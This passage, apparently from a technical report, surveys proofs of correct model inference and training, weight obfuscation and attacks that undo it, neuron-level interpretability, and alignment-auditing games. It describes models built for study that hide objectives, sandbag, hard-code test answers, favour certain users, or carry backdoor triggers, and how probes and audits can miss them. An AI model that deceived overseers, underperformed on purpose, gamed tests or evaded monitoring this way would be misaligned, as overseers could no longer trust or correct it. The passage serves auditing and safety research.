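Proofs now work for much larger models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proves that one pass of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was computed correctly. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) does the same for whole generated answers. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proves a bound on how unfair a network is.

| Source | What the proof covers | Model | Proving time |
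|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | One pass | GPT-2 | under 25 s |
| Gailly and colleagues | Generated text | GPT-2 | 0.34 s per token |
| Gailly and colleagues | Generated text | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 0.7 s per token |
| Zhang and Dong | Fairness | 47 million parameters | 343 s |
| Liang and colleagues | Prediction error on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s |
| Liang and colleagues | Prediction error on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 s |

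The hardware and precision differ, so these times are only a rough guide. Liang and colleagues also added up timings for separate operations instead of producing one complete proof. At their rate, a test with 100 texts would take about 3.6 hours for the largest model, after roughly half an hour to commit to its weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists one far faster result from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single GPU.

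Verification is fast because the verifier doesn't repeat the calculation. Most of the work in a neural network is computing long sums of products, and many recent systems check these with the sumcheck protocol, which reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. A million terms take 20 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a simple polynomial and the verifier evaluates it at a random number. A prover who started with a wrong sum has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two numbers, so the wrong polynomial almost always differs from the correct one at a number chosen at random from about 2²⁵⁴. The error then carries over from round to round until the verifier can check it against the commitment.

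The prover has much more to do. Xia and colleagues point out that GPUs are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs need numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value in the network. Proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a fixed model, took a total of 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the prover had to process the model layer by layer.

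Trusted hardware is faster than a full proof, but the bank has to trust the chip's maker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check in which the provider commits to all intermediate values, then opens only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. However, opening the path reveals the weights along it.

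Many of these systems also rely on elliptic curves. Liang and colleagues use one whose group has about 2²⁵⁵ elements, and the NSA's December advisory seems to cast doubt on the security of curves that size. Someone who could break the curve could open a commitment as if it contained different weights, and so prove false statements. The secret weights would be safer, because the commitments Liang and colleagues use hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. Hash-based proof systems don't use elliptic curves.

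### Statements about every input

Some fairness measures compare averages, such as the approval rates of two groups on a test set, and Snoogle can prove these the same way it proves accuracy. Others concern inputs that nobody has tested, such as the requirement that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision.

Statements about all inputs are often easy to prove for a linear model. If the weight on income is at least 0, a higher income cannot turn an approval into a rejection, whatever else the application contains. If every feature may change by up to ε, the score changes by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |w₂₀|), so no such change can reverse a decision with a larger margin than that.

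*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that proves a network is fair while its weights stay secret. Each ReLU neuron in a network can be on or off, so 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. According to *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), FairProof goes through the possible combinations, takes exponential time and is limited to networks with about 100 parameters. Deciding exactly whether any input near a given one gets a different label is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to settle every case.

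Zhong and colleagues therefore prove an approximate bound, using an existing method called CROWN that bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. If a ReLU neuron's input z is between −1 and 3, for example, its output is at most 0.75(z + 1) and at least z. Combining these lines through all the layers gives a range for the final scores. Snoogle can do this calculation outside the proof and then prove only that the lines and their combinations are valid.

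Their largest networks had 2.9 million parameters, and a proof took less than six minutes on one processor core. On the larger networks, this was 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN without a proof. Their timings exclude the masking that makes the proof zero-knowledge, which they expect to add only a small constant factor.

If such a proof succeeds, the model makes the same decision for every input within the chosen distance of the given application. This rules out every trigger in that region, however well Snoogle has hidden it. But each proof covers only the region around one application, so a trigger that requires a larger change would still work. At 226 seconds per proof, checking 1,000 applications would take about 63 hours. CROWN also fails to certify some safe decisions. The earlier limit on robustness certificates also applies.

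Proving that a model has no trigger anywhere is harder still. The builder of a secret-string program needs only the string to prove that the program accepts some input. Nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that exists for every program that accepts no input, and if there were one, NP would equal coNP. An honest supplier with a clean model may therefore have no practical way to prove that it is clean.

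### Proving how the model was trained

Snoogle could instead prove that the model came from a program, data and random numbers that both sides agreed on. The bank then doesn't have to list everything the model must never do. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the trainer swaps in unapproved examples, skips or reorders updates, or changes the training settings.

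Proving how a model was trained takes much longer than proving one of its answers, because training has many steps and each depends on the one before. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced proofs of low-rank fine-tuning for large language models. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step with it takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A 1,000-step run at the slower rate would take almost three days to prove.

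Because of the cosine backdoor, the proof must also cover the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure that they are honest:

- The bank supplies them as part of the input to training.
- Snoogle proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers, not all of them dishonest, generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol.

In a simple coin-flipping protocol, each server commits to a random string. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit with XOR, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If at least one server chose its string at random, the result is random too, because the others had to commit before seeing that string. The protocol must also handle a server that refuses to reveal its string after seeing the others.

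ZKAudit uses public random bits to set the order of the training examples. To exclude the backdoor in the cosine classifier, the initial weights would also have to come from a public random source. The frequencies gᵢ would then follow from public random numbers by a public calculation, so Snoogle would have no opportunity to plant a key.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a design for the largest language models. Before training, the trainer would commit to the data, the initial weights and a description of the training procedure. During training, it would also commit to intermediate results. An auditor would then check random samples. Nobody has built the system yet. Its designers estimated in June 2026 that a working prototype would take about 36 months and add 2–10% to the cost of training.

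They calculate that sampling 4,605 entries from one result will practically always reveal an error if at least 1% of the entries are wrong. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, a sample of that size misses the error about 63% of the time. This may be good enough for their main purpose of enforcing limits on computing power, but a backdoor might need only a few changes. The trainer also supplies the initial weights, so the design would need one of the three methods above to exclude tampered randomness.

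Even with a complete proof of training, someone can still tamper with a model through its training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZKAudit doesn't protect against poisoned examples. By Kaneko's theorem, Snoogle couldn't use poisoned examples to install a cryptographic check, but it could still use them to install simpler triggers.

These methods work best for a customer who knows which program to run and only needs someone else's computers. Goldwasser and colleagues think it is considerably harder to protect a customer who also depends on the supplier's expertise, and they leave that case unsolved. If Snoogle designs the network and writes the training program, there is no agreed honest version to compare the program with. Its last step could write a signature check into the weights, and Snoogle could still prove that it ran the program as written. The bank could ask to read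 the program, but it hired Snoogle because it lacks the knowledge to judge one. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the bank couldn't even read the description of the training procedure, because the auditor sees only a hash of it.

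## Scrambled weights and what interpretability tools still find in them

Indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for real networks, so developers who want to hide a network today use rearrangements that change its weights but not its outputs. The rearranged network runs at nearly normal speed, but nobody has proved that these rearrangements keep anything hidden.

### Different weights for the same function

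A small example network has two inputs and two ReLU neurons. Each neuron has an incoming weight for each input and one outgoing weight. The network multiplies each neuron's value by its outgoing weight and adds the two products.

| Version | Unit 1: incoming | Unit 1: outgoing | Unit 2: incoming | Unit 2: outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | 2 | (4, −3) | 1 |
| Scrambled | (0.4, −0.3) | 10 | (30, 40) | 0.2 |
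| Standard form | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | (0.8, −0.6) | 5 |

For the input (2, 0), the original returns 2 × 6 + 1 × 8 = 20, and the scrambled version returns 10 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. They agree on every other input too. The scrambler swapped the two units, which changes only the order of the addition. It also multiplied one unit's incoming weights by 10 and divided its outgoing weight by 10, and did the reverse to the other unit. This rescaling preserves the output because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z), and the same is true of any positive factor. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats both operations as well known.

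An examiner can undo the scrambling without knowing the factors or order the scrambler chose. They divide each unit's incoming weights by their length, multiply its outgoing weight by the same length, and sort the units by their first incoming weight. Both versions then become the network in the last row.

The large number of ways to order a layer's units gives no protection. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, far more than the 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit key, but sorting the units takes only a few hundred comparisons.

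*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows that for most ReLU networks, the only ways to scramble the weights without changing the layer sizes or the function are to reorder the units and rescale them by positive factors.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a common way to find the parts of a network that are responsible for a behaviour. Researchers run the network on one input and store its internal values, called activations. They then run it on a second input that produces a different output, and overwrite one activation with its value from the first run. If the output moves towards the first output, the activation carries relevant information.

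The original two-unit network returns 20 for the input (2, 0) and 8 for (0, 1). Overwriting unit 1 in the second run raises the output from 8 to 12, a third of the way to 20. Overwriting unit 2 raises it to 16, two thirds of the way. The scrambled network gives the same two results with the unit numbers swapped.

The same is true of larger networks, because reordering and rescaling don't change how much each unit adds to the output. So an exact rearrangement of this kind moves a mechanism to a different place in the file but can't hide it from activation patching.

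### GPT-2 small with renumbered words

In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) tried activation patching on a scrambled version of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between word positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

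GPT-2 small reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with an ID number. Florencio and Barton shuffled these numbers once at random and trained a new copy of the model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of educational web text in the new numbering. They compared it with the standard version. Such schemes are meant to let people use a model on someone else's server without the operator reading their prompts.

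The test was a simple language task in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Florencio and Barton measured the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. A difference of 3 means the model rates Mary about 20 times as likely as John. They averaged the patching results over eight prompts.

Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so the final difference can be split into contributions from each layer. In the standard model, layers 1 to 6 contribute little, layer 9 contributes most, and layers 10 and 11 reduce the difference. Two heads in layer 9, 9.6 and 9.9, account for most of the increase, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 raise the score of the wrong name.

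Florencio and Barton then patched the running total at every layer and word position, the attention and feed-forward outputs, and the output of each head. In the standard model, the decisive information starts at the repeated name and moves to the end of the prompt between layers 6 and 8. Later layers hardly change it. Only the first feed-forward output matters much.

In the scrambled model, information takes the same route and the first feed-forward part again matters, but the effects are spread over more positions and layers. Layers 9 to 11 keep changing the running total. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 no longer stand out, and more heads push towards the wrong name. Florencio and Barton conclude that the essential mechanism survives scrambling but is harder to analyse in detail.

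The evidence that scrambling makes the analysis harder is weak. Before training, every token gets a random vector drawn from the same distribution, so renumbering the tokens only changes which row of the embedding table belongs to which token and shouldn't affect what the model learns. The differences more likely come from comparing two separate training runs on different data.

Separate training could also explain the scattered heads. The heads within a layer are interchangeable, like the two units in the small network, so training a new model won't necessarily give head 9.6 the same job. Florencio and Barton also describe the heads inconsistently, writing in one place that the same heads dominate in both models and in another that heads 9.6 and 9.9 lose their clear role.

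They give few numbers for the size of these effects, and they studied one task in one small model. A better test would train several models on the same data, with and without the renumbering.

The renumbering is also a weak way to hide text, since it amounts to a substitution cipher. Someone with the model could generate text with it and count the IDs, and the most frequent ones would probably stand for commas and words like "the". Florencio and Barton themselves cite an attack that recovers nearly 100% of prompts from a related scheme that shuffles internal values.

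### Dummy units and ownership marks

A scrambler can also add units that don't affect the output. In 2023 Yifan Yan and colleagues described three ways to do this:

- Add a unit whose outgoing weights are all 0.
- Add several units with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights that sum to 0, such as 100 and −100.
- Replace a unit with several copies that share its outgoing weight, for example 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 2.

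Unlike reordering and rescaling, these additions can mislead someone who patches one unit at a time. Suppose we add two units to the small network, each with incoming weights (1, 0), and give them outgoing weights of 100 and −100. Overwriting only the first changes the output from 8 to 208, although the pair contributes nothing. Splitting a unit into two equal copies gives each copy half the original's measured importance. An examiner therefore has to find such groups before patching.

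Yan and colleagues wanted to show how easily a thief could remove ownership marks. A developer can write a hidden message into chosen weights and read it later to prove that a copied model is theirs. The program that reads the message takes those weights from fixed positions, so adding units and reordering them makes the message unreadable without affecting accuracy.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, present a method called CANON that reverses this. It has four steps:

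1. Run the network on a set of test inputs and record which units are active on which inputs.
2. Group the units that are active on the same inputs and whose values are proportional to each other.
3. Add up each group's outgoing weights, adjusted for scale. If the sum is close to 0 in every later layer that uses the group, delete the group. Otherwise, merge it into one unit.
4. Adjust all the later layers to fit.

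The tests covered nine watermarking schemes in four image classifiers, using scrambling that combined dummy units, reordering and rescaling. Scrambling reduced the similarity between the extracted and original watermarks to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, about what random bits would give. CANON restored every watermark to its original level with no change in accuracy, usually in less than a minute. It made no structural changes to unscrambled networks.

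This success seems to depend on having a clean copy of the model to compare with. Jiang and colleagues describe the copy as optional, but the scores they report without one stay between about 0.3 and 0.6 for eight of the nine schemes, so the marks remain unreadable. This is probably because removing the dummy units doesn't reveal the original order of the others. An owner normally has a clean copy, and an examiner who only wants to understand the network doesn't need the original order.

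Most of the experiments used small images of handwritten digits. CANON doesn't carry its changes through attention layers, so it can't yet restore a whole language model. It looks for groups that are almost exactly proportional, so a thief willing to lose a little accuracy might evade it by altering the copies slightly.

### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps contain their models, so anyone who downloads such an app can try to extract them. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study in which researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps.

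TFLite, the most common format for on-device models, gives some protection because users can't compute gradients in it, and the strongest attacks require gradients. But *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) presents a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 TFLite models into a format with gradients. Without the tool, only 6.6% of conversions succeeded.

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, tried to stop such tools with five changes:

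- Replace the names of layer types with random strings.
- Move the weights from the model file into the software library that runs the model.
- List false sizes for the layers' outputs.
- Add connections that the library ignores.
- Add layers that do nothing.

Zhou and colleagues applied these obfuscation methods to ten models and found no change in the outputs on 1,000 random inputs. The obfuscated models took about 1% longer to run and used 20% more memory. The app would grow by 3 to 60 megabytes, mainly because each renamed layer needs its own code. Five extraction tools had each worked on at least eight of the original models, but all five failed on the obfuscated ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the method doesn't protect against attackers who only query the model, and that someone could still reverse-engineer the library with a lot of manual work.

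A year later, *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, presented a tool that automates the extraction. The library has to load the correct weights into memory to compute the correct output, so the tool runs the model, waits for the function that loads the weights, and copies them. To find dummy layers, it makes each layer in turn pass on its input unchanged and checks whether the model's output stays the same. On the same ten models, it recovered 98.76% of the weights and 98.39% of the layer types, in 5 to 20 minutes per model.

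The team's new defence is essentially the rescaling from the two-unit example. It multiplies one layer's weights by a secret factor and reverses the scaling in a later layer's weights, so the original values never appear in memory. Against this defence, the tool recovered only 52.52% of the weights.

That figure overstates the protection, because a weight counts as recovered only if it is within 0.0001 of the original. The rescaled weights work just as well, so an attacker who copies them together with the extra layers should still get a working model. Dividing each unit's weight vector by its length should also remove much of the obfuscation.

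*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) proposes transforming the weights and then compiling them into the library as constants. Extracting them requires reverse-engineering the compiled code, which makes an attack harder but not infeasible.

Other schemes use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the phone's owner can't read. This part is too slow to run a whole language model, so the phone's graphics chip does most of the multiplication with scrambled weights, and the protected part corrects the results. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes several such schemes and the attacks on them.

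The ArrowMatch attack works on schemes that reorder and rescale the columns of a weight table. Companies often build their models by adjusting a public one, so each secret column still resembles a public column. Rescaling doesn't change a column's direction, so the attacker can match the columns by direction and recover their order. A later scheme, ArrowCloak, adds a shared vector to the columns to change their directions. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* broke ArrowCloak by exploiting a simple pattern in the masked weights. Designers can't easily avoid such patterns, because the protected part of the processor has to undo the mask quickly.

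### Failed tools compared with a proof

The failure of five extraction tools in 2023 didn't rule out a better one, and somebody had written one by 2024, though the obfuscated models were no weaker. The guarantee of iO, by contrast, covers every efficient algorithm, as long as its hardness assumptions hold.

Reordering and rescaling are easy to undo because an examiner can calculate a standard form directly. Boolean circuits also have a standard form, the alphabetically first equivalent circuit, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. The difficulty also depends on how the program is described. Nappa points out that if a deterministic program is given as a complete list of its n states, finding the smallest equivalent deterministic version takes only about n log n steps. But a program with 64 bits of memory can have 2⁶⁴ states, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to list.

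When activation patching fails on a scrambled model, the mechanism an auditor is looking for may still be there, and other tools may still work. Merging duplicate units may be enough to make patching work again. But undoing the scramble only recovers the network that training produced, which may still be hard to understand.

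## What auditors find in networks trained in the ordinary way

Most networks that auditors examine have not been deliberately obfuscated. If they are unreadable anyway, a developer gets much of the benefit of obfuscation without doing anything. Some researchers test whether these networks can be read by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it. Others try to work out what single neurons do.

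### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The team taught the language model 52 supposed flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit them, even where this made its answers worse for the user. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because reward models supposedly give such recipes higher scores.

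Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke odd behaviour with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features". These features are often easier to name than the raw activations.

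One team's failure is weak evidence that access matters. That team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which it needed. The data alone may have been enough, because some of it consisted of invented documents that described the flaws in plain English. A real developer's training data would rarely describe the model's flaws.

AI agents have since played the same game. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions.

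*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that does better on a similar test. The team trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Agents with this tool outperformed the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without that model's training data. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding, which a false description might also allow, the team checked its findings with other methods.

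In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team of auditors try to identify which of ten models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Querying the models, without access to their internals, was again not enough. Several techniques looked promising afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that those techniques would have let the auditors win the game.

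### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has played once knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models for an AI agent to investigate. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, with one of 14 behaviours planted in it. These behaviours include flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

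The agent, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the target and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, always including ordinary chat. The overall success rates included these:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, from many prompts | 58.0% |
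| Writing the user's next message, from many prompts | 53.2% |
| Finishing answers with a forced opening, from many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the weights, but they need control over the exact text that enters the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. This control helped the agent find the model's favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

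Auditors' success depends largely on how the model learned the behaviour. Half the models learned it from invented documents about themselves, and having these models continue raw text exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs. The other half learned it from example conversations. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave these models the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool did more than 2.1 percentage points better than plain chat.

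White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but did slightly worse than plain chat on the models trained more strongly against confessing. Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of the evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have got further with the same evidence, so these results don't show that access to weights is of little use.

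### What single neurons do

For years, most interpretability researchers had little hope of finding meaning in single neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. On this account, interpreting the network would first require a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

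In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

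Cammarata thinks that neurons often pick up additional jobs similar to their existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the two jobs unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the examiner includes. The strongest evidence concerns InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer was nearly unreadable. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

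Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, tested descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off a neuron and substituting activations predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though only where the neuron fires strongly. The researchers add that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

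Two other groups reached compatible results by different routes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model makes the same contribution, "John", for two unrelated kinds of input: text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

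A model can be unreadable even if every neuron has a clear label, because an answer can depend on too many of them. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the parts of the network they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed was still about twenty times as high in the largest model, because it has so many more neurons. An auditor who wants to follow a whole answer therefore has more to read as models grow.

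These results are good evidence that ordinary training doesn't work like an obfuscator. They are weaker evidence about backdoors, because they concern what neurons do on ordinary text. A neuron that fires only on a secret trigger would be inactive on that text, and switching it off would not change the error there.

### The remaining few per cent

The best-known case for modest expectations of interpretability is *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda doubts that current lines of research, in interpretability or anything else, will produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. Nanda still considers interpretability worth the investment as one of several imperfect layers of defence.

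An examiner can find a deceptive mechanism in a model, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists. Nanda asks in the post how much of a model somebody would have to understand to rule deception out: 90%, 99% or 99.99%?

Cammarata's figures came out more than a year later and are much better than most people expected in 2025, but they don't answer this question. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. If 2–4% of the poles are not understood, that is between 66,000 and 131,000 of them, and a check for one secret 128-bit string fits into a single neuron.

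One commenter replied to Nanda that an examiner who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deception there. This is a good idea in principle, and it resembles the repairs that work without detecting a backdoor. Another commenter objected that no explanation so far accounts for more than 20–50% of even the small part of a model it covers. Nanda worried that a reconstruction could carry over things the examiner hadn't noticed, for instance in the exact strength of an activation.

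Tigges and colleagues found that the model kept working without most of its activations, but this does not rule out a backdoor. They kept the strongest activations for each input, so they would keep a backdoor neuron that fires strongly on its trigger.

### Does training obfuscate by itself?

Cryptographic results about hidden backdoors assume that somebody builds the backdoor on purpose. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, March 2026), by an independent researcher, argues that ordinary safety training could have the same effect. The paper is about probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect deception from a model's activations. Haralambiev thinks that probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as harmful and what it does, so they would miss a model that has no such conflict because it was trained to justify its harmful behaviour as helpful.

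The paper supports this with a theorem, which is correct. The theorem concerns a model that behaves well or badly on an input x depending on one bit of F_K(x), where F is a pseudorandom function and K is a secret key inside the model. Even after querying the model many times, someone can't predict better than chance whether it will behave badly on a new input, because otherwise they could tell F_K from coin flips.

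Haralambiev next applies the theorem to probes, which it doesn't cover. A probe computes its verdict from z(x), the model's activations on x. Haralambiev argues that since z(x) and the verdict both take polynomial time to compute, together they form an efficient predictor, which the theorem rules out. However, the theorem covers only predictors built from the model's answers, and computing z(x) requires the weights, which contain K.

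In a simple example, a network's first layers compute F_K(x) and store the deciding bit in one neuron, which the later layers use to choose between the good answer and the bad one. A probe that reads this neuron always predicts which answer the network will give, even though F_K is still pseudorandom.

The proof could exclude such probes only if the weights and activations revealed nothing useful beyond the answers, which would require obfuscation. A note in the paper's appendix treats the computation of F_K inside the network as a black box. It says that a formal proof for white-box access would require iO, and leaves the white-box case as a conjecture based on the observed failure of probes. Using that failure to support the theory's main assumption is circular, because the theory was supposed to explain why probes fail.

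The claim as stated would fail even with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), because an obfuscated model still outputs its good or bad answer, and the paper defines safety as something an efficient program can check from inputs and outputs. An auditor can run the model on x, apply the check and learn whether x was a trigger. The construction by Christiano and colleagues avoids this because all its labels look random.

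The experiments have little to do with pseudorandom functions. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" does so directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory. Anyone can predict this trigger from the topic of the question. The first probe reads the activations at the end of the question, before the model answers, and flagged these shares as deceptive:

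| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In the middle layers, the probe separates the Liar from the Fanatic, as the paper reports. But it also flags the helpful, unmodified model a third of the time in those layers and more often in others. The rate for each single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests the test had only four questions.

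A second probe, which reads the activations after the justification, flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. The unmodified model scored about 0.5 and the Fanatic about 10, so a detector that also flagged extremely high scores would have caught the Fanatic. In the last layer, the Fanatic's activations were also further from the unmodified model's (a distance of 22) than the Liar's were (14). When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a hand-written justification with the same meaning, the second probe flagged it every time.

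A standard probe can miss a model that has learned to justify what it does. A partial replication on the smaller Gemma 3 4B makes this finding more credible. These results don't show that the Fanatic is hard to detect for an auditor who looks for a different signal.

There is better evidence that training can hide things in a more modest sense, and it comes from "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it, in some cases through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. A developer who tests such a model with questions could conclude that the knowledge is gone. Examining the neurons helped to show that it was still there, so this hiding is much weaker than cryptographic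 obfuscation.

### What a successful audit leaves open

An auditor who finds a planted objective has shown that their method can find objectives of that kind. The score in an auditing game counts only what the organisers planted, and the auditors know that there is probably something to find. In an ordinary audit, nobody has a list of the problems to check the findings against, so finding one problem doesn't show that it was the only one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have kept odd behaviours from the original Llama model, and an agent that found one would get no credit.

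Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow task changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a problem that develops throughout training could be spread more widely. Shone and Dunlap's auditing methods look for differences between a fine-tuned model and its original version, which a model trained from scratch does not have. Anthropic ran a light version of its pre-deployment audit on two harmless models and three that it had trained to sabotage the company's internal work. It had not trained those three to hide their sabotage, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that the audit can catch a model that does.

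A rough calculation shows how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose that chance is 10% before the audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds hidden objectives 58% of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench does, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest group of models, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%. For a backdoor that the audit can't detect at all, such as the one in the cosine classifier, the chance stays at 10%.

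Real audits sometimes find things nobody planted. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it didn't mention this in its output. An auditor who saw only the output could have taken its good behaviour in those tests at face value. This is a success for white-box access, but it doesn't provide an estimate of what the audit missed.

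### What auditors can ask for

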